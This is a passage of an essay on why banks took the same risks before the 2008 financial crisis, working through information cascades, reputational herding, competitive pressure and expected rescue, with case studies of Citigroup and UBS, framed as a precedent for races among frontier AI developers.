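# Herding in Risk Acceptance Before the 2008 Financial Crisis as a Precedent for AI Races

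## The 2008 crisis and five explanations for banks taking the same risks

In economics, herding occurs when firms make the same choice because each responds to the others, for whatever reason. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 is one of the best-documented episodes in which to look for it. In the years before the crisis, banks in the United States and Europe built up very similar exposures to American house prices, and rating agencies gave those exposures their highest grade. When prices fell, losses appeared almost everywhere at once. The episode is relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they too choose one after another whether to accept a risk, and each can see what rivals have done before it decides.

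In both settings, a firm can learn from a rival that takes a risk and survives. The rival may have taken the risk because of evidence that only it has. Its survival is also evidence about the risk itself, though weak evidence if the danger rarely shows. A firm may also follow its rival without having learned anything, because it would lose customers by holding back or because its managers would rather fail alongside others than alone.

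### How mortgage losses reached the banks

Until the 1970s an American bank that made a home loan usually kept it and collected the payments. By the early 2000s many lenders sold their loans soon after making them. The buyer, often a Wall Street bank, pooled several thousand mortgages and issued bonds that paid investors from the borrowers' monthly payments, a process called securitization. The issuer divided the bonds from each pool into tranches, which carried different risks because some were paid before others.

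A pool of $100 million might have a senior tranche of $80 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a bottom tranche of $5 million. If defaults cost the pool $10 million, the bottom tranche loses everything, the middle tranche loses a third of its value and the senior tranche loses nothing. Rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard and Poor's and Fitch, gave senior tranches AAA, the same grade as the safest governments and a handful of companies.

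Middle tranches were harder to sell, so banks bought them from many different pools and put them into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities that repackage other debts into new tranches. Most of such a CDO again received AAA ratings, on the reasoning that pools from different parts of the country would not all go bad together. Many CDOs also had a super senior tranche, which had first claim on every payment and which banks treated as almost free of risk.

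The reasoning fails when house prices fall everywhere. If each pool in the example loses $20 million, every middle tranche is wiped out, and a CDO that owns only middle tranches has no income. Its super senior holders lose everything, even though holders of the original senior tranches have not yet lost anything.

Leverage, a firm's assets divided by its own capital, turned such losses into failures. At 30 to 1, a fall of about 3 percent in asset values wipes out the capital. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, found "extraordinarily thin capital" at the five big American investment banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Much of their debt came due the next day, and mortgage securities were often the collateral. An overnight lender that doubts the collateral can decline to renew the loan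 in the morning, without waiting for a default.

The trouble became public in June 2007, when two Bear Stearns hedge funds with heavy holdings of mortgage securities collapsed. Bear Stearns needed a rescue in March 2008. In September 2008, within about ten days, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies it had chartered, let Lehman Brothers fail, and then saved the insurer AIG. *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, a dissent from the Commission's report by three of its members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, counts ten large institutions that failed, nearly failed or changed their structure that month. Panic followed, lending contracted sharply, and the shock ended only in early 2009.

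The dissenters distinguished contagion from what they called a common shock. In contagion, one firm's failure inflicts losses on the firms that had dealings with it. In a common shock, firms with no ties to one another fail at roughly the same time because they have made the same failed bet. A good part of 2008 was common shock, so much of what needs explaining is why firms made the same bet. The Commission's majority remarked of the banks' borrowing that "too many of them were thinking alike", but this doesn't explain why they were.

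### Belief and threshold

A bank deciding whether to buy a CDO or loosen a lending rule in effect compares its estimate of the probability that the risk is safe with its acceptance threshold, the probability of safety above which it goes ahead. The threshold depends on what the bank stands to gain and lose. If it gains one unit when the risk proves safe and loses one unit otherwise, the threshold is 50 percent. If it would lose three units instead of one, the threshold is 75 percent.

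In an information cascade, a later firm treats earlier firms' choices as such strong evidence of safety that it follows them even when its own evidence points the other way. In reputational herding, managers follow others because being wrong alone would hurt their reputations more than being wrong with others. Competitive pressure leads a firm to accept a risk, whatever it believes about that risk, because refusing would lose customers, staff or capital to rivals. A shared-rescue incentive arises when governments rescue firms that fail together, so that firms gain from taking the same risks as others. Finally, many firms may make the same mistake independently, which is not herding.

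### A cascade, step by step

The standard cascade model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). Applied to banks, the model has them decide one at a time whether to accept a risk that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each bank has one private signal, a piece of evidence that the others cannot see, such as its analysts' reading of a sample of loan files. Each signal is right 70 percent of the time, and the banks' errors are independent. Each bank sees what earlier banks decided but not their reasons. Gains and losses are equal, so the threshold for accepting is a 50 percent chance that the risk is safe, and a bank that estimates exactly 50 percent tosses a coin.

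The first bank has only its own signal and follows it, so the second bank can infer that signal from the first bank's decision. If the first bank accepted and the second also has a favourable signal, both signals favour accepting. If the second has an unfavourable signal, the two cancel, its estimate returns to 50 percent and it decides by coin toss.

Suppose both accept. The third bank knows that the first had a favourable signal, but it cannot tell whether the second had one too or merely won a coin toss. It can still work out how often two acceptances would occur in each state of the world:

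- If the risk is safe, the first bank accepts with probability 0.7. The second accepts with probability 0.85, which is 0.7 for a favourable signal plus half of 0.3 for the coin. The product is 0.595.
- If the risk is unsafe, the first bank accepts with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.65, which is 0.3 plus half of 0.7. The product is 0.195.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the risk is safe, given only the two acceptances, is 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or 75 percent. A bank sees an unfavourable signal with probability 0.3 if the risk is safe and 0.7 if it is unsafe. If the third bank sees one, the two weights become 0.1785 and 0.1365, and the probability of safety falls to 57 percent. That is still above the threshold, so the bank accepts the risk even though its own analysts advised against it.

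| Bank | What it has seen | Own signal | Probability of safety | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | Favourable | 70% | Accepts |
| First | Nothing | Unfavourable | 30% | Declines |
| Second | One acceptance | Favourable | 84% | Accepts |
| Second | One acceptance | Unfavourable | 50% | Tosses a coin |
| Third | Two acceptances | Favourable | 88% | Accepts |
| Third | Two acceptances | Unfavourable | 57% | Accepts |

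The first bank's favourable signal cancels the third bank's unfavourable one. That leaves the second bank's acceptance, which more probably came from a favourable signal than from the coin.

The fourth bank learns nothing from the third bank's acceptance, because the third accepts in either case. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also accepts, as does every bank after it. Likewise, if the first two banks refuse, all later banks refuse. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel and the third decides as though it were first. With these numbers, a pair disagrees 21 percent of the time, so the chance that no cascade has begun after ten banks is about 0.04 percent.

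In the long run, the line of banks settles on the wrong choice about 25 percent of the time. Each pair of banks starts a correct cascade with probability 0.595, starts a wrong one with probability 0.195, or starts neither, so the wrong share is 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195). For a signal that is right with probability p, this share is (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

A bank relying only on its own signal would err 30 percent of the time. Watching the others helps only a little, since the hundredth bank in line still errs 25 percent of the time, although the hundred banks together hold enough evidence to settle the question almost beyond doubt. If banks instead pooled their signals and went with the majority, five would err about 16 percent of the time and eleven about 8 percent. Watching others helps even less when signals are weaker. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma,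 2001) calculates that signals that are right 55 percent of the time lead to a wrong cascade 43 percent of the time, while a bank acting alone would err 45 percent of the time.

The outcome also depends heavily on the order of the signals. If the first two banks have favourable signals and the next two have unfavourable ones, every bank accepts the risk, but if the same four signals come in reverse order, every bank declines it.

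### Why cascades break

A long cascade rests on the evidence of the first few banks, even though it looks like overwhelming agreement. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that a public signal can end a cascade even if it is weaker than any one actor's private signal. In the example, the two opening acceptances put the probability of safety at 75 percent, and it stays there however many banks follow. If a public warning arrives that is right more than about 57 percent of the time, the next bank with an unfavourable signal of its own will estimate a probability below the threshold and decline, and private evidence will begin to affect decisions again.

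Repeated public disclosures make wrong cascades much rarer. In the paper's calculations for signals that are right 75 percent of the time, the line of actors ends in the correct cascade with probability 0.81 without public disclosures. An average of one disclosure per thousand actors raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten per thousand raises it to 0.98.

By contrast, conformity that comes from penalties for dissenters, or from direct gains from doing what others do, hardens as more people join. So if banks had been accepting mortgage risk because they inferred from one another that it was safe, modest public bad news should have made them pull back quickly. If they carried on through a run of bad news, they were taking the risk for some other reason.

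### What later work adds

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) surveys three decades of research on the model. Some of the model's numbers depend on details such as what an undecided actor does. In the survey's working-paper text (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), an undecided actor follows its own signal instead of tossing a coin. Two acceptances then always reveal two favourable signals, and the share of wrong cascades in the example falls from 25 to about 16 percent. Other assumptions matter more, and several are directly relevant to banks.

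The most serious difficulty is that the model keeps the cost of accepting fixed, whereas in a market the first purchase pushes the price up. Suppose an asset is worth 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe, and the price rises from 0.50 to 0.70 after one informed purchase. A second potential buyer with an unfavourable signal values the asset at 0.50 and stays away, so others can infer that signal and no cascade starts. Romano (2009), in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, found that laboratory experiments broadly support this, as moving prices seem to inhibit herding.

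Traders may still herd when they are unsure how well informed the others are, or when trading is costly. CDO tranches were seldom resold, so their prices reflected little new information. Even so, cascades are more plausible for decisions that have no market price, such as entering a line of business or dropping a lending standard, than for purchases of a security that trades daily.

A cascade also requires choices with only a few options. A firm that can choose how much risk to accept will accept less if it has doubts, and other firms can infer those doubts from the amount. A bank's leverage ratio or total holding of mortgage bonds can take almost any value, so a cascade is harder to sustain in these decisions than in a yes-or-no decision.

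In a variant of the simple model, each actor must pay for a private signal. Even a small fee then stops everyone after the first from buying one, because the signal could not lead to a better choice than copying. This variant fits some of what happened in mortgage finance. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission wrote that institutions traded securities "they never examined, did not care to examine, or knew to be defective". Only those that knew of the defects had a contrary signal and overrode it. Institutions that never examined the securities may still have been learning from others, so the lack of a warning in a bank's files does not rule out a cascade-like process.

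In the basic model, nobody sees how earlier choices turned out. Seeing the outcomes helps less than one might expect when the danger is rare and hits everyone at once. Suppose an unsafe risk has a 10 percent chance of going wrong in any year. If a firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a risk is safe, and then sees a rival take it for three years without trouble, it should raise that estimate to only 58 percent. If ten rivals had done so and their outcomes were independent, the estimate should be 96 percent. But when ten banks hold the same kind of bond while house prices rise across the whole country, their results amount to one observation, so the estimate should still be 58 percent.

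People do make this error, which economists call correlation neglect. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe models in which actors treat each earlier choice as independent evidence and grow steadily more certain of a mistaken view. Such a herd does not break at the first piece of bad news, which weakens the test based on fragility. Banks that kept taking the same risks despite warnings may have been under pressure from rivals, or may have counted the same evidence more than once.

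Some of the clearest evidence outside the laboratory that people infer quality from others' choices comes from kidney transplants. Doctors offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order. The survey reports a study of American records which found that patients took earlier refusals as a sign of a poor kidney and refused it too, despite a severe shortage. The measured effects in financial markets are smaller. One estimate from New York Stock Exchange data put the mispricing from mistaken herding at 4 percent of asset value, far less than the mispricing of CDOs. Similar behaviour does not prove that a cascade occurred. Romano cites an experiment in which some of the observed herds were not cascades, because participants who acted alike would have acted differently if they had received a different signal.

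Evidence that a bank was in a cascade would need to show that it could see what its rivals were doing and that this made it think the risk was safer. An unfavourable internal assessment, followed by a memo in which staff reasoned that competitors must know something, would come close to proof.

### Reputational herding

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains herding by the incentives of individual managers rather than firms. Managers care about how the labour market judges their ability, so under certain conditions they rationally imitate one another and ignore substantial private information, even though this is wasteful for everyone else.

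Bikhchandani and Sharma give a plain account of the mechanism. Two managers decide in turn, and neither they nor their employers know who is able. Able managers receive informative signals, and two able managers see the same thing, whereas the signals of less able managers are noise. Some numbers make the incentive visible. Let half of all managers be able, let an able manager's signal be right 70 percent of the time, and suppose the first manager has accepted the risk. If employers take the second manager's choice at face value, they will afterwards put the probability that this manager is able at:

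| Second manager's choice | Risk proves safe | Risk proves unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, like the first | 64% | 53% |
| Declines | 20% | 47% |

Accepting gives the second manager the better reputation in both columns. A manager who declines and is proved right ends up with a slightly worse reputation than one who accepts and is proved wrong, because two able managers would never disagree, so a disagreement counts against both. The second manager therefore accepts regardless of the private signal. Employers who understand this learn nothing about the second manager from the choice, which suits a manager who is unsure of being judged able. Devenow and Welch (1996) describe managers who "hide in the herd" for this reason.

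The result that being right alone can be worse than being wrong with others depends on able managers making the same errors. Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required some such correlation. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that herding can occur without it. When signals are independent, a manager gains reputation by matching the eventual outcome and so chooses whatever looks more likely. If managers initially thought the risk even slightly more likely to be safe than not, one earlier acceptance is enough to make the second manager accept despite an unfavourable signal.

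In the symmetric version of the model, managers accept a bet if they put the chance that it is safe above 50 percent, because their reputation depends on whether they are right, not on how much the firm loses if they are wrong. Shareholders who stand to lose three times what they could gain would want a threshold of 75 percent. A bank manager who puts the chance of safety at 60 percent would therefore accept a bet that shareholders with the same information would refuse.

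Pay can have the same effect as reputation. Bikhchandani and Sharma note that managers whose bonuses fall when a benchmark of other investors does better have a further reason to stay close to that benchmark. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found a different fault in bank pay, which often combined a huge upside with a limited downside. Such a contract encourages large bets even by a manager with no competitors to copy.

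Observers can rarely distinguish reputational herding from a cascade by managers' choices alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that with independent two-valued signals and suitable payoffs, the two produce identical outcomes, although their causes are unrelated. Reputational herding and cascades differ in what managers believe and who is judging them. A manager in a cascade thinks the risk is probably safe for the firm and would accept it with personal money. Under reputational herding, one would expect managers to voice doubts in private but keep them out of their decisions. One would also expect more conformity where outsiders compare managers with their peers, and less where the person deciding owns the firm or has a secure position.

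### Competitive pressure

A bank whose own signal is unfavourable puts the chance that a risk is safe at 30 percent. If the possible gains and losses are equal, it needs a chance above 50 percent to accept, so it declines. But suppose declining costs the bank half as much as a bad outcome, because clients take their other business to a bank that accepted. The threshold drops to 25 percent and the bank accepts, though it has learned nothing from its rivals and still believes the risk is probably unsafe.

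Research on investors tends to set this mechanism aside. Bikhchandani and Sharma judged that direct effects of one investor's action on another's payoff were not an important cause of herding in financial markets, except in cases such as bank runs. That is reasonable for a fund choosing shares, which does not lose customers to a fund that bought shares in a different company. But a bank that arranges loans or packages mortgages can lose a borrower it turns away to another lender the same day.

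Evidence of competitive pressure would include internal papers that discuss market share, lost deals or departing staff while the assessment of the risk stays unchanged or even gloomy. Firms under this pressure should welcome a rule that binds all of them, since they could then refuse the risk without losing business to rivals, whereas a firm that had come to believe the risk was safe would see the rule as a needless loss of profit. Firms under pressure should also keep taking the risk despite bad news for as long as their rivals do. The 2007 remark by Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, about dancing while the music plays could reflect either competitive pressure or a belief that the risk was safe, depending on what he thought of the loans.

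### Expected rescue

A government can let one failed bank close or find a healthy competitor to buy it. When many banks fail together, there are no healthy buyers, and the government is under much more pressure to rescue them with public money. A bank that expects this has a reason to take the same risks as other banks, so that if it fails, they fail too. If the state would bear two thirds of the loss, the threshold in the example again falls from 50 to 25 percent, but only if enough other banks have taken the same risk. A bank that expects to be rescued because of its own size also has a reason to be reckless, but it gains nothing from taking the same risks as its rivals, so its behaviour is not evidence of a shared-rescue incentive.

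Events in 2008 are a poor guide to what banks had expected. The government helped Bear Stearns, let Lehman Brothers fail and saved AIG, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that this inconsistency added to the panic. Better evidence would come from before the crisis, such as whether lenders charged less to banks they expected the government to save. Hennessey and colleagues point out that several large American university endowments and some state pension funds also took on too much housing risk. Endowments had no obvious claim to a bailout, so the expectation of rescue cannot be the whole explanation, though it may still account for how much risk the largest banks took.

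### The same mistake, made independently

Firms that analyze the same facts with the same tools will often reach the same conclusion independently. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding". In their example, a rise in interest rates leads many investors to sell shares at once, but each would have sold even if the others had not.

Much about the period before 2008 fits this description. Banks and rating agencies relied heavily on mathematical models, and those models drew on much the same record of American house prices, in which a steep nationwide fall had not occurred since the 1930s. Hennessey and colleagues stress that Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland had housing bubbles too, some with little American-style securitization, and that cheap credit also inflated commercial property and risky corporate debt. They attribute this to savings flowing out of China, other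 developing countries and oil producers, together with a general fall in the return that investors demanded for bearing risk. They leave open whether that fall came from a change in taste, a bubble mentality or a mistaken belief that the world had become safer.

The breadth of the boom is evidence against any explanation that depends on a few Wall Street firms watching one another. Firms could still have influenced one another, because a shared cause can start a boom and rivalry can then prolong it.

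A shared error also calls for a different remedy. In a cascade, the banks' private signals are independent, so the banks can make good decisions if they disclose what they know. If all the signals come from the same flawed data, pooling five of them leaves the error at 30 percent, the same as with one signal. The evidence that distinguishes a shared error is about what a firm would have done if its rivals had behaved differently. Firms that made the same choice before they could see each other's, or in markets where they had no competitors, probably erred independently of their rivals. The same is probably true of firms whose internal case for the risk rests on house-price data and default models and never mentions a competitor.

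Records of who bought what, and when, rarely show why banks took the same risks. Bikhchandani and Sharma concluded that statistical studies might filter out common reactions to public news, but that separating the remaining causes of herding would be difficult without data on what market participants expected. Some of that evidence exists for the banks of 2008, in e-mails, board papers and sworn testimony. The testimony needs more careful reading than the other documents because most of it dates from after the losses, when a banker facing lawsuits had good reason to say that everyone had made the same honest mistake.

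## Citigroup's leveraged loans and the remark about the music

Charles Prince became chief executive of Citigroup, one of the world's largest banks, in 2003. In a July 2007 interview in Japan, quoted in a Time blog post, he told the *Financial Times*, "When the music stops, in terms of liquidity, things will be complicated." By liquidity he meant investors' readiness to put up money. He added that until the music stopped, "you've got to get up and dance", and that Citigroup was still dancing.

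Prince was talking about private-equity buyouts, though people often quote the remark as a confession about subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. In a buyout, an investment firm such as KKR or Carlyle buys a company mostly with borrowed money, and the company then owes the debt. A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already carries heavy debt. Citigroup was one of the biggest lenders for buyouts, and Prince denied that it was pulling back. He expected the boom to end at some point, but he thought there was too much liquidity for the turmoil in subprime mortgages to disrupt it. *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, uses his words in the heading of its part on leveraged loans and commercial property.

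### How buyout loans became riskier

Lenders usually protect themselves with covenants, which are promises in the loan contract. A borrower might promise to keep its debt below six times its yearly earnings, and the lender checks every quarter. If the borrower breaks the promise, the lender can demand better terms while the company still has something to pay with. Covenant-lite loans, which spread during the boom, leave out these regular tests. Payment-in-kind loans let the borrower pay interest by adding it to the debt. A company that owes $100 million at 10 percent and pays no cash for three years ends up owing about $133 million, and the lender has learned little about whether the company can pay.

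Both kinds of loan delay defaults, since a company cannot break a covenant it never gave or miss a cash payment it does not owe. Time's post mentioned a new Moody's report that defaults on risky corporate debt worldwide were at their lowest since 1995. Looser terms would themselves hold the default rate down for a while, so the low rate was weaker evidence that the loans were safe than it seemed.

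Banks planned to sell most of their leveraged loans to investors. A bank promised the money when the buyout firm made its bid, and took a fee for the loan. On a $1 billion loan with a 2 percent fee, it would earn $20 million if investors paid full price. If they offered only 90 cents on the dollar, the bank would have to keep the loan or sell it and lose $80 million after the fee. By the middle of 2007 the large banks had promised many loans that they had not yet sold, which they called the pipeline. That summer investors became reluctant to buy, but the banks still had to honour their promises.

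In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), Prince said that leveraged lending was the investment bank's biggest worry in the summer of 2007. On 15 August he wrote to Citigroup's directors that whatever they had read about the credit markets, "the reality is probably worse". He named leveraged lending and subprime as the two problems, and said Citigroup's exposure to subprime was the more limited.

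Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York concluded in 2007 that Citigroup's managers had not fully appreciated the market risk of the loan pipeline, according to minutes that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used at a hearing. Prince knew that the terms were poor, but the bank made its own mistake by underestimating how much it could lose while it waited to sell the loans.

### Prince's explanation and his appeal to regulators

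The Commission's investigators questioned Prince in March 2010, after reminding him of the law against lying to them. He told them that private-equity firms had pushed the banks into terms very favourable to the borrower. The loans were legal, but he questioned whether they were "smart for the lender to do". But he thought it "impossible" for any one large bank to stop making them. He said the banks could not agree to stop together either. If he had called his counterparts to propose it, lawyers would have warned him that he could go to jail.

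At a public hearing on 8 April, Prince was more specific about what Citigroup would have risked by stopping. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the finance blog Naked Capitalism, he said that the bank could have lost market share or key employees, and that it could not tell its bankers it was sitting out and "expect to have any people left". Bill Thomas, the Commission's vice chairman, compared him to a lemming. Prince said that he had asked regulators to curb risk-taking across the industry, and the blog's author wanted to see evidence that he had.

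Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, describes in his memoir a dinner for Wall Street chief executives at the New York Fed on 26 June 2007. Paulson writes that Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, asked whether, given the competitive pressures, regulators could restrain some of the riskier practices, and whether they could "order us not to take all these risks". Investigators later read this passage to Prince, and he confirmed saying something to that effect. He remembered arguing that no bank could back away from buyout lending on its own and that the banks could not lawfully agree to do so together, so regulators should consider directing all of them to tighten up.

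### Why Citigroup kept making the loans

Competitive pressure fits this evidence best. Prince thought the terms were bad and cited his rivals as the reason he could not stop, whereas a banker in an information cascade would have thought the loans safe. He also asked for a rule against the loans before Citigroup's losses, and the officials he asked had some power to act. A bank that trusted the loans would have had little reason to make that request.

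He did have some confidence that the boom would last a while longer. If the end of the boom would cost a bank three times what another year of buyout lending earns, the bank should lend only if it sees more than a 75 percent chance that the boom will last the year. If withdrawing would itself cost as much as that year earns, in lost staff and clients, the threshold falls to 50 percent. A chief executive could then see a 40 percent chance of trouble within the year and still keep lending.

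This reasoning assumes that the bank knows its possible losses. The blogger Yves Smith, whom Time quoted in an update to its post, objected that Prince seemed very sure he would know when to leave. Every other bank also planned to stay as late as it could, so he was probably underestimating how quickly conditions could change. If all the banks try to sell at once, each loses more than it would by selling alone.

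Reputational herding is harder to rule out. Prince told the investigators that outside analysts' earnings forecasts set the standard for the securities business, and a chief executive who lent less than his rivals would have had to explain the lower profits. He also voiced his doubts in private while the bank went on lending, as one would expect of a manager who feared standing out. However, the losses he named, of staff and market share, would have hurt Citigroup whatever anyone thought of his judgement.

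The evidence gives little support to the idea that banks took the same risks because they expected to be rescued together. Prince was asking officials to limit a risk that the banks shared, and a bank that hoped to gain from a joint rescue would have wanted no such limit.

### The super senior holdings

The losses that ended Prince's career came from CDOs. He told the investigators that CDOs had not been "on the radar screen at all" when he made the remark about the music.

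Citigroup's investment bank created CDOs and kept many of the super senior tranches. In June 2007 it told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had $14.6 billion of them. A presentation from September 2007 listed another $24.5 billion in liquidity puts, which were promises to provide the money if investors who had financed super senior tranches with short-term debt could not find buyers for new debt. The same presentation listed $3.2 billion of other CDO holdings. Although the figures come from different months, they add up to $42.3 billion, close to the $43 billion that the Press Herald gave in its report of the 2010 hearing.

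Prince put Citigroup's super senior CDO positions at about $40 billion, or 2 percent of its $2 trillion balance sheet. He resigned in November 2007, when Citigroup announced a subprime write-down of $8 billion to $11 billion, according to RealClearMarkets' *Commissioners Blast 2 Former Top Executives at Citigroup* (2010). The write-down was roughly a fifth to a quarter of the CDO exposure.

The traders who held the tranches knew about them, and Prince assumed that several layers of managers above them did too. Prince said he first learned of the tranches in September 2007, when Thomas Maheras, co-head of the investment bank, brought them up at a meeting. Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary on Citigroup's board, said he also learned of them that month. The New York Fed's minutes support this account, recording that the nature, origin and size of the CDO exposure surprised many senior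 managers and directors.

### Why the bank thought they were safe

In a presentation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Citigroup cited the rating agencies' view that a super senior tranche had less than a 0.01 percent chance of default. At that rate, the expected loss on Citigroup's $40 billion holding was less than $4 million, even if a default wiped out the whole tranche. The bank therefore left the holding out of the presentation's total for subprime exposure. A bank has reasons to reassure its regulator, but the presentation predates the losses, so it is better evidence of what Citigroup believed than anything its executives said in 2010.

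Prince also remembered colleagues, including the chief risk officer, David Bushnell, telling him that house prices would have to fall 30 percent nationwide before Citigroup had problems. Prices had fallen much less than that when the bank took its write-down. Citigroup had to value the tranches at market prices, so it took losses when investors and rating agencies lost confidence, well before as many homeowners had defaulted as the stress tests assumed.

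The CDO traders also took comfort in having always managed to sell what they made. In September 2007, Michael Raynes, who ran the business, gave Prince a presentation on what had gone wrong. He listed the traders' reliance on future sales instead of a hedge, and the use of the balance sheet for super seniors "without a defined hedging strategy". The positions were within the bank's risk limits.

This suggests that the traders misjudged the tranches themselves. They expected to lose only a few million dollars, so they needed no encouragement from rivals to keep the tranches. The government later rescued Citigroup, with $45 billion according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout*, but the hope of a rescue would have added almost nothing to the traders' reasons for holding them.

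Competition still helps explain why Citigroup had so many tranches to keep. Another internal presentation from September 2007 ranked the bank first or second in the CDO business. From 2005 to 2006, its deal volume grew 50 percent but its revenue grew only 30 percent, so it earned about 13 percent less on each dollar of deals. The whole market grew 95 percent, so Citigroup was also losing share.

To keep earning fees, an arranger had to find somewhere to put the super senior tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness* describes how AIG, which had insured many of them, began to withdraw, and securities firms took on more of the risk from their own deals. Citigroup could keep the tranches at little cost only because it thought they were safe. Prince did not know whether his traders had tried and failed to sell them or had been content to hold them.

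### Signs of learning from others

Nothing in Prince's interview or the documents shown to him indicates that Citigroup's traders thought the super senior tranches must be safe because other banks held them. Their belief also withstood bad news better than a belief formed in an information cascade should. On 30 July 2007 Prince's staff e-mailed him a presentation estimating that CDOs built on subprime mortgages had already lost $50 billion to $100 billion across the industry. Yet Maheras insisted until he left in October that Citigroup was "never going to lose a penny" on the super seniors. Losses in the lower tranches did not change his mind, because those tranches were designed to absorb losses before the super seniors did.

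When Citigroup did learn from its rivals, it became more cautious. Prince said other firms' actions were among the signs that made him uneasy that autumn. After one competitor announced a large write-down, Citigroup's finance staff inferred the competitor's valuation model and considered it alongside their own.

Something closer to a cascade happened between banks and their regulators. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that supervisors had recognized that CDOs could concentrate risk instead of spreading it, but had concluded that Wall Street knew what it was doing. When they warned banks about complex products, they left out mortgage securities and CDOs, whose risks they considered well understood. Prince cited the regulators' presence as one reason nobody at the bank had been alarmed. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported from the hearing that examiners were "embedded" in Citigroup,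 and Prince said they had made the same error of judgement as its managers. If the examiners were relying on the bankers, the bankers could learn nothing new about the tranches from the examiners' silence.

There is less evidence of reputational herding. Prince said that if he had told Maheras in the spring of 2007 to sell the super seniors because he feared a housing collapse, he would have "sounded like a lunatic". This shows how much a doubter might have risked by speaking up. But Prince had never considered giving that order, and he said he had not known the bank held the securities.

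### How far to trust Prince's account

Prince had good reasons to tell the story this way. He was less to blame if competition had forced Citigroup to make bad loans and everyone had misjudged the CDOs. Courthouse News reported that he also pointed at the regulators during the hearing, saying that "the Fed saw everything". Phil Angelides, the Commission's chairman, told Rubin that he had been either "pulling the levers or asleep at the switch".

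The account of the buyout loans is fairly well supported. The 2007 press report confirms what the remark was about, and Paulson's memoir confirms the appeal to regulators. The account also reflects poorly on Prince, because it means he knew the terms were bad and kept lending.

Prince's claim that nobody doubted the super seniors before October 2007 is weaker. He acknowledged that some hedge funds had bet against the housing market, and he described Bushnell and the finance chief, Gary Crittenden, urging caution while Maheras was still at the bank. Some Citigroup staff had also warned about the mortgages it was buying. On 9 September, Rubin e-mailed Prince to complain that Maheras had reportedly not given a clear answer about the positions. Prince said he first heard of them about a week later. He may have misremembered the date, since he told the investigators that the events of those weeks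 had run together in his mind.

Prince's claim that no bank could stop on its own is also too strong, because Citigroup had stayed out of another business that its rivals were in. Its consumer division did not offer option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers choose how much to pay each month, or subprime loans on which the debt could grow over time. Prince thought such loans depended too much on rising house prices. By his account, not offering them lost the division revenue for several years. The investment bank was less strict. It packaged subprime mortgages made by other lenders, and it had extended credit lines to mortgage lenders worth more than $11 billion in total, according to the investigators. Prince said he learned of these credit lines only at the end of his time at the bank.

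## UBS and Fannie Mae: growing into the risks their rivals had taken

Citigroup was already a leader in the businesses that hurt it, while UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, and Fannie Mae started from weaker positions. In 2005 UBS and Fannie Mae each compared itself with competitors, concluded that it was falling behind, and then took on more American mortgage risk in the last years of the boom.

### The gap in fixed income

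*Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (April 2008) describes a review of the fixed income business, which dealt in bonds and other debt, that UBS's investment bank carried out with outside consultants in 2005. Since 2002 the business had lost ground to leading competitors and slipped in the industry's revenue rankings. For each product, a consultant compared UBS with a "composite leader" made up of the top three banks, and found gaps in credit, securitized products and commodities. The consultant advised UBS to invest selectively to close these gaps, and identified mortgage securities, including subprime ones, as a significant opportunity to raise revenue.

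A composite leader is a demanding standard. Suppose one bank leads in mortgages and trails in commodities, and another does the reverse. The composite does well in both, so each bank appears to have a gap. More importantly, the consultant measured revenue without considering how much risk UBS could bear if it expanded. Risky bonds pay more interest than safe ones until they go bad, so during a boom the banks with the highest revenue may be the ones taking the most risk.

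UBS announced publicly that it wanted its investment bank to become a market leader. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the regulator's summary of its investigation, found that this goal conflicted with the board's limited appetite for risk. UBS repeatedly turned down requests for higher risk limits and proposals for leveraged loans, the business that Charles Prince thought Citigroup could not leave. It preferred securities it expected to sell easily. A bank that wants to grow quickly without taking obvious risks has good reason to buy large amounts of assets that look very safe, as super senior tranches did.

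### Cheap money and a small margin

UBS created CDOs and sold most of the tranches, but the super senior tranches paid so little interest that few investors wanted them. UBS kept them as a long-term investment and bought more from rival issuers. Its holdings reached $50 billion just before the crisis, compared with about $40 billion at Citigroup.

The investment made sense only because the traders' funding was cheap. UBS had a credit rating of AA+, close to the top grade, so it could borrow at low rates. It lent the money to all its divisions on the same terms, whatever they planned to do with it, and those terms were better than competitors gave their own traders. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS meant these terms to support the investment bank's growth.

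Suppose a super senior tranche pays 0.2 percentage points more than the traders' cost of funds. A $1 billion holding earns only $2 million a year, but a $50 billion holding earns $100 million. If UBS had charged the traders another 0.2 points for funding, they would have made no profit. The trade was profitable because funding was cheap, and the thin margin gave the traders a reason to build an enormous position. UBS set no hard limits on the growth of its balance sheet until mid-2007.

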